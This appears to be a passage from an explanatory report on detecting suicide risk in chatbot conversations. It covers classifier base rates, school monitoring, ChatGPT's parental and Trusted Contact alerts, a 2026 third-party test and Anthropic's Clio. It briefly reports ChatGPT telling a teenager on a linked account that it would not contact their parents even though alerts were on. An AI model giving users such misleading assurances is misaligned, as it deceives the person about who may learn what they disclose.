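How often a warning is wrong depends on both the classifier and the base rate, which outsiders can't measure for a private chatbot. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculated that the first figure amounts to 1.2 million people a week, as ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users.

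OpenAI based these estimates on real ChatGPT traffic, using its taxonomies and an automated detection system. It called the analysis initial and warned that the numbers might change materially as its methods improved. It said small differences in measurement can greatly affect the result because the conversations are so rare. It also said it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases, but it did not publish the system's sensitivity or specificity.

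Without those figures, it is hard to know how far to trust the 0.15%. If the system wrongly flagged one harmless user in every thousand, false alarms would amount to 0.1% of users, or two-thirds of the estimate. The estimate could also be too low, because it covers only explicit signs and so might well have left out Maya's hint.

OpenAI's post also reports that more than 170 clinicians helped with the work, and that those who rated ChatGPT's replies agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. They were judging whether a reply was desirable, not whether the user was in danger, and clinicians may agree more often about danger. The psychologists who reviewed flagged Ash conversations reached the same verdict in 332 of 343 cases, though some of that agreement may be because many of the false alarms were obvious.

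OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new estimate of how many were at risk.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 users and 0.15% of them, or 1,500 people, are at risk. Its classifier has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 1,350 of the people at risk and misses 150. It has a specificity of 99%, so it also flags 1% of the 998,500 users who are not at risk, which is 9,985 people. Of the 11,335 people it flags, 1,350 are at risk, a precision of about 12%.

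The general formula is:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

When the base rate is very low, false positives outnumber true positives unless specificity is almost perfect. If the provider sent an alert about everyone the classifier flagged, about seven in eight alerts would be false.

A reviewer could then read every flagged conversation. If the reviewer recognises 90% of the real cases and correctly dismisses 95% of the false ones, they confirm 1,215 of the 1,350 people at risk and wrongly confirm 499 of the others. Precision rises to about 71%, but the system now misses 285 people instead of 150, and somebody at the provider has read the flagged conversations of 11,335 users, most of whom were never in danger.

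The provider could instead raise the classifier's threshold. Suppose this cuts sensitivity to 60% and raises specificity to 99.9%.

| Design | At risk and warned about | False alerts | At risk and missed | Precision | People whose conversations a reviewer reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 1,350 | 9,985 | 150 | 12% | 0 |
| Classifier and reviewer | 1,215 | 499 | 285 | 71% | 11,335 |
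| Higher threshold alone | 900 | 999 | 600 | 47% | 0 |
| Higher threshold and reviewer | 810 | 50 | 690 | 94% | 1,899 |

Accuracy therefore requires some loss of privacy. A reviewer has to read thousands of private conversations to spare thousands of families a false alarm. The provider can reduce the reading by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more people who need help.

The table probably overstates reviewers' accuracy, because it assumes that their mistakes are independent of the classifier's. A dark joke that the software misclassifies may mislead a person too. The table also understates the problem of scale. With 900 million weekly users, the lower threshold would send about ten million people's conversations to reviewers every week. A provider of that size has to use a much higher threshold or a far better classifier, or replace most of the reviewers with a second model.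 With a second model, people would read fewer of the conversations, although the provider's computers would still process the text.

### Published error rates

Nelson and colleagues compared Verily's filter with two general-purpose filters, one from OpenAI and one from NVIDIA. They tested all three on their own 1,800 messages and on 794 messages from an NVIDIA dataset. Two clinicians had checked the NVIDIA dataset's labels and corrected some of them. Nelson and colleagues also projected how precise each filter would be if 0.5% of messages showed a crisis.

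| Filter | Test messages | Sensitivity | Specificity | Projected precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | Verily | 99.0% | 99.2% | 38.3% |
| Verily | NVIDIA | 98.2% | 85.9% | 3.4% |
| OpenAI | Verily | 41.9% | 99.9% | 67.8% |
| OpenAI | NVIDIA | 88.2% | 89.9% | 4.2% |
| NVIDIA | Verily | 75.9% | 75.6% | 1.5% |
| NVIDIA | NVIDIA | 90.7% | 88.6% | 3.8% |

Verily's filter had a precision of 38.3% on Verily's own messages but only 3.4% on NVIDIA's. Its specificity was high on Verily's messages, probably in part because they were easy to classify. The harmless ones were about things like appointments, insurance and test results, and 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger outright. If crisis messages made up 0.05% of all messages, as OpenAI estimates, the filter's precision would fall further, to about 6% on Verily's messages and 0.3% on NVIDIA's.

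OpenAI's filter did badly on Verily's messages partly because some were about neglect or psychosis, which it was not built to detect. In the categories it covers, it caught 92% of messages about violence towards others, 70% of those about self-harm and 68% of those about suicide. Verily's filter caught 99%, 94% and 94% respectively. Both filters caught the highest share of messages in the violence category, but these were single, simulated messages, and people planning real violence may be less open about it.

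The Ash study is more informative because it used real conversations, although only from users who had agreed to share them for research. Clinicians who didn't know the software's results read a random sample of 600 conversations and found six with signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. At the three-flag threshold, the language model that screened the conversations had flagged all six, along with five that showed no such signs. Its sensitivity was therefore 100%, its specificity 99.2% and its precision 55%. With only six real cases, though, its true sensitivity could be as low as 54%.

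Its precision was also higher because 1% of the sampled conversations showed signs of risk, as one might expect in a mental health support app. If only 0.15% had shown such signs, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 15%.

The classifier that runs inside Ash did less well. Across the 20,000 conversations, it caught 456 of those that the judging model flagged and missed 80 that clinicians then confirmed. Even if all 456 were genuine, it missed about 15% of the genuine cases in that group. Stamatis and colleagues count only three of the 80 as failures because the chatbot offered crisis resources in the other 77. That is reasonable for a system meant to help the user directly, but if the classifier had been used to alert parents, none of the 80 conversations would have triggered an alert.

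### Jokes, stories and research

A novelist writing a character's suicide note, a student preparing a talk on suicide prevention and a person in despair may all type almost the same sentence. Their purposes differ, but the text may not show how. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, writes that users' intentions are "often genuinely ambiguous", and its tests include a separate group of unclear requests, such as fiction, research and indirect expressions of distress.

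Anthropic's classifier flags possible suicidal thoughts and, deliberately, fictional scenarios about suicide. Claude's website then shows a banner pointing to sources of help. Including fiction is sensible here because a novelist can ignore the banner. The same flags would be a poor trigger for alerts to family, because the novelist's family would be told that she might be suicidal.

Asking about the user's purpose does not solve the problem, because the user can lie. Stamatis and colleagues gave several chatbots prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, then added the line "This is for a presentation", and harmful answers generally became more common. A classifier will miss people who lie if it accepts such explanations, but will flag many students and writers if it ignores them.

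Jokes are even harder. People often say they want to die when they mean that they are embarrassed or have an exam, but some mean it and take it back when they see the reaction. Maya would write "I was joking" in either case, so software can't tell which it was from that sentence alone, however well it reads it. Her earlier messages might help, or a question from someone who knows her.

Slang also makes danger harder to detect because it changes quickly. Nelson and colleagues included terms such as "unalive" for suicide, but a filter tested on current slang may miss newer terms.

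### From worrying words to a suicide attempt

These error rates measure how closely software's judgments of what someone wrote match a clinician's. Predicting whether that person will attempt suicide is harder. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019), a review of 64 models in studies with more than 14 million participants, found that most classified people well overall. But when most of the models predicted deaths by suicide, 1% or less of the people they flagged died that way. Suicide is so rare that even a good model mostly flags people who will not die by it.

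Newer methods have not changed this much. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies. In those that followed groups of patients, the algorithms identified fewer than half of the people who later died by suicide or needed hospital treatment for self-harm. Precision was 6% for suicide and 17% for self-harm. The researchers judged the algorithms too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who should get treatment, although they rated only three of the 53 studies as having a low risk of bias.

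They also calculated a typical algorithm's precision in different groups. In the general population, where about 0.01% of people die by suicide each year, it would be about 0.1%. Among people who had recently left hospital after harming themselves, 16% of whom do so again within a year, its precision for repeated self-harm would be 66%. An algorithm that is useful in a hospital could therefore be nearly useless when applied to everyone with a chatbot account.

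Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, think critics focus too much on precision. They want models to estimate a probability instead of sorting people into high and low risk, and they argue that the right threshold depends on the clinical context. This is convincing when a doctor responds by asking one extra question, but less so when the response is to tell a mother that her daughter may be suicidal. With a response as mild as an extra question, it hardly matters that most of the patients flagged turn out to be safe.

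Most of these models used health records, insurance claims or official registers, not conversations. A message telling a chatbot about a plan for tonight is much more recent evidence than a medical file, so a conversation classifier might predict better. But most people who gave the most worrying answer on the PHQ-9 made no recorded attempt, so even direct disclosures have limits as predictors. Many of these people still needed help, and an alert about them could be worthwhile even if no attempt would have followed, but it should describe a sign of distress rather than forecast an attempt.

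### What happened in schools

American schools have already tried automated warnings on a large scale. Companies such as Gaggle, GoGuardian and Lightspeed scan what students write on school accounts and devices, and alert staff to possible self-harm or violence. *Beyond the Classroom* (Cai, 2026) reports that Gaggle alone serves more than 5.8 million students. Unlike someone who receives an alert without a transcript, school staff can often see the words that triggered a warning, but these systems still show what happens when software sends warnings about real children.

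False alarms are common. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reports that Gaggle alerted the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials dismissed almost two-thirds of them, including over 200 from homework. One student set off an alert by editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Reason (2024), summarising a *New York Times* investigation, mentions Missouri students whose messages about hunting trips or research into the Ku Klux Klan led to alerts.

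A precision of about one-third is better than the 12% in the worked example, but the Lawrence figures don't show how many students in danger Gaggle missed. Comparable figures are scarce. UC San Diego's *Study Finds That School-Based Online Surveillance Companies Monitor Students 24/7* reports that most of these companies publish little or nothing about their error rates.

Some of the harm came from how adults responded. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl made an offensive joke in a school chat about killing Mexicans after her friends teased her about her tan. Gaggle's software flagged it, and the police arrested her that morning. Her mother says officers strip-searched the girl and held her overnight. State law required schools to report any threat of mass violence immediately. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the system as intended. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500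 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations. Some of these may have saved lives, but the totals don't show how many were necessary.

Other students lost control of private information. According to Newsday, a school district in Vancouver, Washington, accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 sensitive student documents through links that needed no password. At least six students had written about being gay or transgender, or about struggling with their gender. Gaggle has since limited access without a login to the first 72 hours. It says emergency contacts need this access to respond quickly at night. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate reported that an alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to their family, which Maya might fear too. The school board stopped using Gaggle.

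The American Academy of Pediatrics warns that biased algorithms can misjudge the risk for particular groups of students, and that alerts may bring students of colour into contact with the police. In Lawrence, current and former students are suing the district over its monitoring. A federal judge ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of their legal fees because it had broken the state's open-records law (Schneider, 2026, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*).

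Schools and companies also claim large benefits. Officials in Lawrence say Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. GoGuardian says its Beacon software has protected nearly 20,000 students from physical harm since 2020, according to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*. The company also credits Beacon with ending student suicides in Neosho, Missouri, which had averaged two a year and then had none for four years. These claims don't show what would have happened without the software. A district may adopt it after an unusually bad period, and suicides would probably have fallen afterwards anyway.

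The most substantial evidence of a benefit comes from *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, which compares 65 counties that used Beacon for a sustained period with 1,236 that did not. Youth suicide rates were similar in the two groups before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 they were 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for county population and region. That is encouraging, but 26.4% is a very large effect for software that watches only school accounts and devices, and counties that bought Beacon may also have hired more counsellors or recovered faster from the pandemic. The researchers say the study offers limited evidence of cause and effect.

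In a March 2025 article, Newsday found no independent study showing that such monitoring measurably reduces student suicides or violence. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote a 2023 report on the subject for the research organisation RAND, pointed out that more alerts will not prevent suicides at a school without enough mental health counsellors to respond.

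## How do chatbots warn a parent or trusted adult, and do the warnings arrive?

School monitoring systems often let staff read the words that triggered a warning, but chatbot companies mostly tell parents less. OpenAI began sending parents alerts without transcripts in September 2025, and Meta did the same in July 2026. Outsiders struggle to find out whether these alerts arrive in time, and a large test published in October 2026 led to a dispute over what it had measured.

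### How ChatGPT alerts a parent

If Maya's mother wants alerts, she sends an invitation from her own ChatGPT account to Maya's phone or email address, and the accounts are linked only if Maya accepts. Maya could also invite her mother. OpenAI currently lets a parent link to several teenagers, but a teenager can link to only one parent at a time. Linking the accounts turns alerts on by default, although they may take a few hours to start working.

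According to OpenAI's *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of the launch announcement, software looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of specially trained people reviews what it finds. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and push alert. The company said it would sometimes raise a false alarm but preferred that to staying silent.

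The warnings are short. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment by an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for children, reproduces two of them. In one, OpenAI told the parent that it had recently detected a prompt from the child, whom it named, that "may be related to suicide or self-harm", but did not say when the conversation took place. From a message like this, Maya's mother couldn't tell whether Maya had written something that night or three days earlier, or whether she had mentioned a plan. If she asked OpenAI's support staff for the transcript, they would refuse.

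Maya can unlink the accounts at any time. The alerts then stop, and OpenAI notifies her mother. This makes Maya's consent more meaningful because she can withdraw it, but it also lets a teenager turn off the alerts just before the conversation they are meant to catch. The notice might frighten her mother too, and it contains even less information than an alert.

### Violence and disordered eating

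In July 2026 OpenAI began telling parents when it bans a linked teenager's account over violence. A teenager who writes about hurting classmates but isn't banned won't trigger a notice. OpenAI says it does not intend the notices to cover fiction, gaming, discussion of news or politics, general anger or abstract questions. Jokes are not on that list, although an offensive joke led to the arrest of the 13-year-old in Tennessee.

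OpenAI says on its help page that it may review these bans differently from self-harm concerns, so a parent can't assume that a trained reviewer has read the conversation.

According to OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), the company consulted Moonshot, an organisation that works to prevent online violence. Moonshot's founder, Vidhya Ramalingam, supported notifying parents "with a route to more context". Parents will want that context, because a child could be banned for a detailed plan or a single angry threat. But OpenAI does not share the transcript, so parents depend largely on what their child is willing to tell them.

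On August 18, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a third kind of alert, for eating disorders, along with study tools and other safeguards for users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media reports that these alerts did not start until September 10. As with self-harm alerts, a trained reviewer checks the concern before OpenAI sends one.

It is harder to decide when an alert about eating is justified. Many teenagers talk about dieting, and an eating disorder may show up as a pattern over months, without any single alarming statement. When a reporter asked which conversations would trigger these alerts, OpenAI said only that any conversation indicating possible "serious self-harm" could, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. Parents therefore have little idea what the new alerts cover.

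### Trusted Contact

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the May 7 launch of a separate feature for adults. A user nominates one adult, such as a friend or relative, who has a week to accept. If software detects talk of suicide that suggests a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to reach out to the contact first and suggests ways to start the conversation. Trained reviewers then decide whether to send the notification.

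| | Parental notifications | Trusted Contact |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The teenager accepts a link with one parent, and either can end it | The user chooses the contact, who must accept, and either can end it |
| Notice to the user | OpenAI's rules mention none before review | ChatGPT tells the user before any review |
| Reviewer access | Reviewers evaluate concerns about self-harm and eating; the process for violence bans may differ | Reviewers may read the conversation before OpenAI sends a notification |
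| Content | The type of concern, any account ban, and sources of help | That suicide came up in a worrying way, and advice on checking in |
| Speed | OpenAI has committed to less than an hour once the accounts are linked | OpenAI aims to complete its review in under an hour |

Trusted Contact is closer to good clinical practice, in which a therapist tells the patient before telling anyone else. The user has a chance to speak to the contact first, and can choose someone who already knows the private facts behind the crisis. If Maya were an adult, she could pick a friend who knew she liked girls, but as a teenager she can only link to a parent or guardian.

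After the advance notice, a user who does not want help could remove the contact or stop typing. OpenAI accepts that risk for adults. It would probably be harder to accept for a 13-year-old, but a teenager who first learns of the alert when a parent walks into the room may not confide in the chatbot again.

OpenAI also limits what it tells the contact, but it can't limit what the contact does with the information. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises worried contacts to ask the person directly about suicide. If they can't reach the person, it suggests they consider turning to someone else the person trusts. That is sensible in an emergency, but it means people the user did not choose can learn of the concern.

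ChatGPT may also mislead teenagers about who will find out. Common Sense Media published a screenshot from a linked account registered to a 16-year-old, in which ChatGPT said it would not contact the user's parents even though notifications were on. This may be literally true, since reviewers make the decision, but a teenager would take it as a promise that their parents won't be told. This should be fairly easy to fix, because ChatGPT could explain that reviewers may decide to notify parents.

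### What other companies tell parents

Meta began its own alerts on July 16, 2026, for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. They started in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and Meta planned to extend them worldwide by the end of the year, according to Good Morning America's *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026). A person reviews every alert before Meta sends it, according to Vikhyat's *Meta AI can now alert parents when teens discuss self-harm*. Like OpenAI's process, this adds a reader whom the teenager never meets. Meta said in *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) that it was also working on ways to alert first responders when someone seemed at imminent risk of suicide.

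Maya's mother would get Meta's weekly topic list whether or not anything was wrong. The categories include school, entertainment, travel and writing, and The American Bazaar (2026) lists fashion, food and holidays as examples under "Lifestyle". With up to ten topics a week, she could see 520 entries in a year without any alerts. Each entry reveals little, but together they could show when Maya's interests changed or when health questions became frequent.

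The list has a practical advantage over alerts because a parent who sees new topics each week knows the connection is working. An empty list is less informative. Meta says "No topics available yet" means the teenager's prompts were too short or lacked enough context to categorise, so Maya's mother could see that message after a week of one-line chats, whatever they were about.

Character.AI, whose users chat with fictional characters, introduced a weekly email for parents in March 2025. It listed how much time a teenager spent on the service and which characters they talked to, but not what they said. In November 2025 the company stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters, which removes the conversations a parent might need to hear about, at least for teenagers who give their real age. Google opened its Gemini chatbot to children under 13 in 2025 through Family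 Link, its parental-control service. Parents could turn Gemini off, and Google told them when their child first used it.

Semafor reports that Anthropic requires users to enter a birthday showing they are over 18. A teenager who lies about their age would have an adult account with no parent linked to it.

### What parents and teenagers want

In the study by Driscoll and colleagues, most parents wanted alerts and just over half wanted full transcripts. ChatGPT therefore offers the most popular option but withholds the transcripts that many of those parents also wanted. The sample was small, and the parents did not experience the effects of their choice, such as a child who stops talking to the chatbot or opens a secret account.

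Parents may also want more information in the alerts, and Common Sense Media recommends that OpenAI add the time of the conversation and other details. The time would help Maya's mother connect the alert to a bad evening, but it might also help her work out what the conversation was about. If the alert gave the time as 11 p.m. on Sunday, and she had heard Maya crying on the phone to her friend at 10, she could infer more about the conversation than OpenAI meant to tell her.

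The medical studies described earlier offer some guidance on teenagers' views. A promise of confidentiality with exceptions made students more willing to return to a doctor, while most girls at the Wisconsin clinics said routine reports to their parents would put them off. Teenagers may therefore accept a rare alert they know about in advance more readily than a weekly list. But neither study involved chatbots, and a friend's story about a false alarm might quickly change teenagers' minds.

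What families say they want may also differ from what they do. Torney and Radesky write in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that parental controls on social media don't help most families, because people don't understand them or don't use them. Semafor notes that teenagers have little incentive to give their real age and link a parent's account. Those who agree to do so may be the ones who already talk to their parents, and they may need alerts least.

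### The October 2026 test

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts through ChatGPT. It ran about half before ChatGPT for Teens launched, between July 13 and August 17, and the rest afterward, between August 25 and September 28. Many of these prompts were unrelated to alerts and tested homework help, whether ChatGPT behaved like a friend, and whether it noticed teenagers who had signed up as adults. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe.

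To find out what would trigger an alert, the testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each one to a parent's account before starting to chat. They played four characters:

- a 14-year-old with suicidal thoughts and an abusive father;
- a 13-year-old who was harming herself;
- a 17-year-old who was severely restricting her food after earlier residential treatment;
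- a 16-year-old who was purging and hiding it from her family.

Each character disclosed the danger explicitly within the first few exchanges. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to 45 minutes, and two of the characters also had hour-long versions.

None of the linked parents received an alert. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe* (Fowler, 2026), the institute's own account for general readers, describes a tester who said she wanted to make a plan to end her life and triggered no alert.

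The testers did receive alerts in a separate exercise, in which they sent long series of mental health prompts from other accounts over several weeks.

| Exercise | Accounts | Prompts | Alerts | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New accounts | More than a dozen | Conversations of up to an hour | 0 | None arrived |
| Before the launch | One, registered to a 13-year-old | 990 | 2 | Three hours and three days |
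| After the launch | One, registered to a 13-year-old | 450 | 2 | Within an hour |

The accounts that triggered alerts had a history of hundreds of sensitive prompts, while those that triggered none were new. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework all year and then mentions suicide for the first time may get no more protection than a new user.

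The test doesn't establish this flaw, which would be serious, because the accounts differed in other ways that could have affected the result. The new accounts were free and were used for continuous conversations in character, while the accounts that triggered alerts were paid and received prompts on many conditions. The dates also raise a question about the institute's explanation. The alert about suicide that followed the launch came from testing on August 28, three days after that round of testing began, so the account could have had weeks of sensitive history only if testers had been using it beforehand. The eating-disorder alert came from testing on September 11, the day after OpenAI turned that feature on.

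In the case of the 14-year-old with the abusive father, a tester wrote that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. A reviewer who read that might have good reason not to alert him. A clinician in the same position might call another relative or child protection, but with only one parent linked, OpenAI has no other parent to alert. The lack of an alert could have been a software mistake or a reviewer's sensible decision, and the testers couldn't tell which.

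### What "two alerts across 450 prompts" counts

News coverage focused on how few parent alerts the test triggered, as in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). Readers can easily get the impression from this figure that ChatGPT ignored 448 cries for help.

All 450 prompts came from a single account, the one used after the launch, and they were not 450 separate conversations. The total excludes prompts from the new accounts that triggered no alerts. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided beforehand that 251 of the prompts, but not the other 199, warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline number or a referral to a doctor. The prompts covered many conditions, and the institute's mental health testing as a whole included psychosis, mania and substance use, none of which OpenAI lists as a reason to notify parents.

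A prompt can call for a hotline number without calling for a message to a parent, and one alert can cover several messages about the same danger, so dividing two alerts by 450, or even by 251, doesn't give the share of dangers that the system caught. On this account, the parent received one alert about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating, each within an hour of testing on that topic, which was the fastest result of the three exercises.

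The testers kept writing about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, but OpenAI did not repeat either alert. A parent who checked in after the first alert, and whose child said everything was fine, would not have learned that the conversations were continuing. An alert after every message would be exhausting, but OpenAI could send another after a set time, or when the danger seemed to increase.

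Alerts seem to have become faster. In November 2025, according to Engadget, Common Sense Media found that they took at least 24 hours to arrive. The two alerts before the August launch took three hours and three days, while the two after the launch arrived within an hour. With so few alerts, the improvement might be chance, but it is consistent with OpenAI's commitment to notify parents in under an hour.

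ChatGPT's replies to teenagers also matter, because they are the only safeguard for a teenager without a linked parent. Before and after the launch, the testers sent the same 201 prompts that warranted a crisis resource. The share of replies offering a hotline, a named type of professional or a general medical resource fell from 77% to 74%. The share naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, while the share encouraging the user to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. OpenAI told Fried that its own larger-scale data showed ChatGPT displaying hotlines to under-18s more often during this period (*Not safe for kids*, 2026).

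In one exchange resembling Maya's, a tester on a linked 13-year-old's account described going three days without sleep and hearing voices, then said it was a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, though it still recommended talking to an adult. Common Sense Media argues that a request like this should count as a possible sign of danger. That seems right, because a frightened teenager might well take back what they said this way.

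### OpenAI's reply and the testers' answer

OpenAI said the test did not reflect how its safeguards work. Its main objection was that alerts don't work immediately on newly linked accounts. In a statement reported in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), the company said most of the testing "may have begun and concluded" before the parental controls were active. A representative told Tech Times UK that OpenAI checks the parent's identity when the accounts are linked, to avoid connecting a child to the wrong adult. The check can take several hours, though it is often much faster. The delay happens only once, not with each alert.

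Common Sense Media replied that OpenAI had disclosed this delay only after the tests. After Common Sense Media sent it a draft to check for factual errors, OpenAI said that accounts need to be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. The institute rechecked its new accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for more. It maintained that none of the accounts had produced a timely alert, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a Reuters story.

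OpenAI's objection weakens the test considerably but does not invalidate it. The accounts linked for less than three hours provide little evidence about whether the system recognises danger, so only the others count. Common Sense Media does not say how many others there were. If there were 12, a system that caught 22% of such conversations would have a 5% chance of missing all of them. If there were five, a system that caught 45% would have the same chance. The testers also reused four characters, so the conversations were not fully independent, and the real uncertainty is greater. Even so, the result would be unlikely if the system caught most explicit disclosures on new accounts, unless reviewers recognised the conversations as fake.

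The delay also can't explain why an alert on an account that was already producing them arrived three days after the first disclosure, or why no repeat alerts came after the launch.

The delay also means that a mother who links her daughter's account because she is worried about tonight may get no alerts until tomorrow. OpenAI has since added the waiting period to its help page, but a parent who sees that the accounts are linked may not look there. A message saying that alerts are now active would be more useful.

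Both sides have interests in the dispute. Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other technology companies, including some whose products it evaluates. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* says that the institute has complete editorial independence. The organisation also advised OpenAI on the original parental controls. Robbie Torney, a director at Common Sense Media, called those controls "a good starting point" but now criticises the alerts. These ties don't suggest a bias against OpenAI, although an advocacy group may gain attention from a severe rating. OpenAI has a commercial interest in reassuring parents.

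### A quiet week or a missed warning?

Suppose Maya's mother links the accounts and hears nothing for a month. Maya may be fine. She may also be using a second account, talking to another company's chatbot, or writing in a way that the classifier misses. Or a reviewer may have read a conversation and believed that she was joking. Her mother gets no warning in any of these cases, so she can't tell which is true.

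A month without an alert should reassure Maya's mother more if the system catches a larger share of serious disclosures. Suppose she thinks there is a one in 50 chance that Maya will tell ChatGPT about a serious danger this month. If the system catches 90% of such disclosures, a month without an alert lowers that chance to about one in 490. If it catches only 10%, the chance is still about one in 55. OpenAI doesn't publish the system's detection rate, so she can't tell which estimate is closer.

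Withholding the transcript makes this problem worse. School staff who can read students' messages, or parents who can read the transcript, may notice that the software missed something. Maya's mother can't check, so she has to rely on the provider or outside testers. She may even become less watchful. If she used to ask Maya every Sunday how she was and now waits for an alert, an unreliable system could leave Maya worse off than no system.

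A provider could remove some of the uncertainty without revealing anything Maya wrote. It could send parents a monthly message confirming that the accounts are still linked and the alerts are active, and let them send themselves a test alert. The test would show that alerts arrive, but not that the system can detect a real danger.

Parents would also need figures on how the system performs. Torney and Radesky ask how many families have linked accounts, how long alerts take to arrive and how often the system fails to send one. In the Engadget article, a critic named Golin asks how many chats OpenAI flags and reviews each day, how many people review them and how long they spend on each chat. According to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, which would be a good place for these figures.

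### What a fair test would need

The testers and OpenAI would first have to agree on which conversations should lead to an alert. Clinicians could label each script before anyone sends it, with separate labels for showing a hotline number and messaging a parent. Some scripts should include a reason not to tell the linked parent, such as violence at home. Others should be harmless, such as a scene from a novel, homework about suicide prevention or a joke about an exam. Without enough of these, a system could score perfectly by alerting parents about everything.

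Testers would then link all the accounts at least a day in advance and confirm that alerts were active. To test whether account history affects alerts, they would randomly assign each account no history, months of homework conversations, or weeks of sensitive conversations. Every group would have the same scripts, mix of ages and subscription type. If the accounts with sensitive histories produced more alerts, history would be the likely cause.

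The test would need far more than a dozen accounts. If 100 accounts each disclosed a serious danger and 80 triggered an alert, the true alert rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 87%. Testers should record when the danger first became clear and when the alert arrived, and keep some accounts running afterwards to see whether the parent is alerted to a second crisis.

OpenAI should not know in advance which accounts belong to the testers, because reviewers might give them special attention. After the test, it would need to reveal what happened to each conversation. A tester who receives no warning cannot tell whether a classifier missed the disclosure, a reviewer dismissed it, or the email never arrived, and each failure needs a different fix. An independent researcher could examine the records under a confidentiality agreement. Since the conversations would be fictional,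 this would not expose any real teenager's words.

Scripts written by adults can only partly reproduce how teenagers talk. Maya never said outright that she wanted to die, and she took back the hint she gave. A test with only explicit disclosures would not show whether her mother would get a warning.

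## How can patterns across many conversations be reported without anyone reading them?

A provider has to look across millions of conversations to find out how many other teenagers hint at suicide and then take it back, as Maya did. No team could read that many, and most users would not want a team reading their conversations, so software has to produce the aggregate report.

Anthropic's Clio, which the company announced in December 2024, is the best-documented system of this kind.

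### How Clio works

Clio starts with a sample of conversations. A small, cheap language model answers a set question about each one, such as what the user is asking for. Tamkin and colleagues call each answer a "facet". The model is told to use at most two sentences and to leave out phone numbers and all proper nouns, including names and places. Ordinary code computes simpler facets, such as the number of messages. For Maya's Sunday evening conversation, the answer might be "The user asked for help with chemistry homework and mentioned feeling cut off from friends."

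Another model then turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Clio's embeddings each have 768 numbers, which act as coordinates. Answers with similar meanings have nearby coordinates even if they share few words. "Asked how to balance a chemical equation" would be close to "needed help with a science worksheet" and far from "wanted a recipe for lentil soup".

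Clustering sorts these points into groups. Clio uses a common method called k-means. An analyst chooses the number of groups, k, and the program picks k starting centres. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. In a large run, k can be many thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact values secret because someone running a network of fake accounts could use them to work out how much activity would go unnoticed.

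Clio then requires each cluster to include a minimum number of conversations and a minimum number of separate accounts, so one person who returns to the same unusual problem a hundred times can't form a cluster alone.

A larger model describes the clusters that remain. For each one, it receives 50 answers from inside the cluster and 50 similar ones from just outside, to help it pick out what is distinctive. It writes a name of up to ten words and a two-sentence description, and is again instructed to leave out private information. A model then rates the privacy of each description from 1 (could identify an individual) to 5 (could identify nobody). Clio removes clusters that score 1 or 2. Anthropic accepts a score of 3, which means the details might narrow the search to a few thousand people.

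Nobody can browse thousands of clusters, so Clio's last step is to arrange them in a hierarchy. Claude proposes broader headings for related clusters, merges duplicates and assigns each cluster to the heading that fits best. It repeats this until the top level has a manageable number of headings. An analyst could start with education and work down to balancing chemical equations. Running Clio from start to finish costs about $49 for 100,000 conversations, or a twentieth of a cent each.

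Anthropic's staff don't have to read any conversations for Clio to report patterns, but the company's computers process every word in the sample and the company still holds the text. Clio therefore offers output privacy without input privacy.

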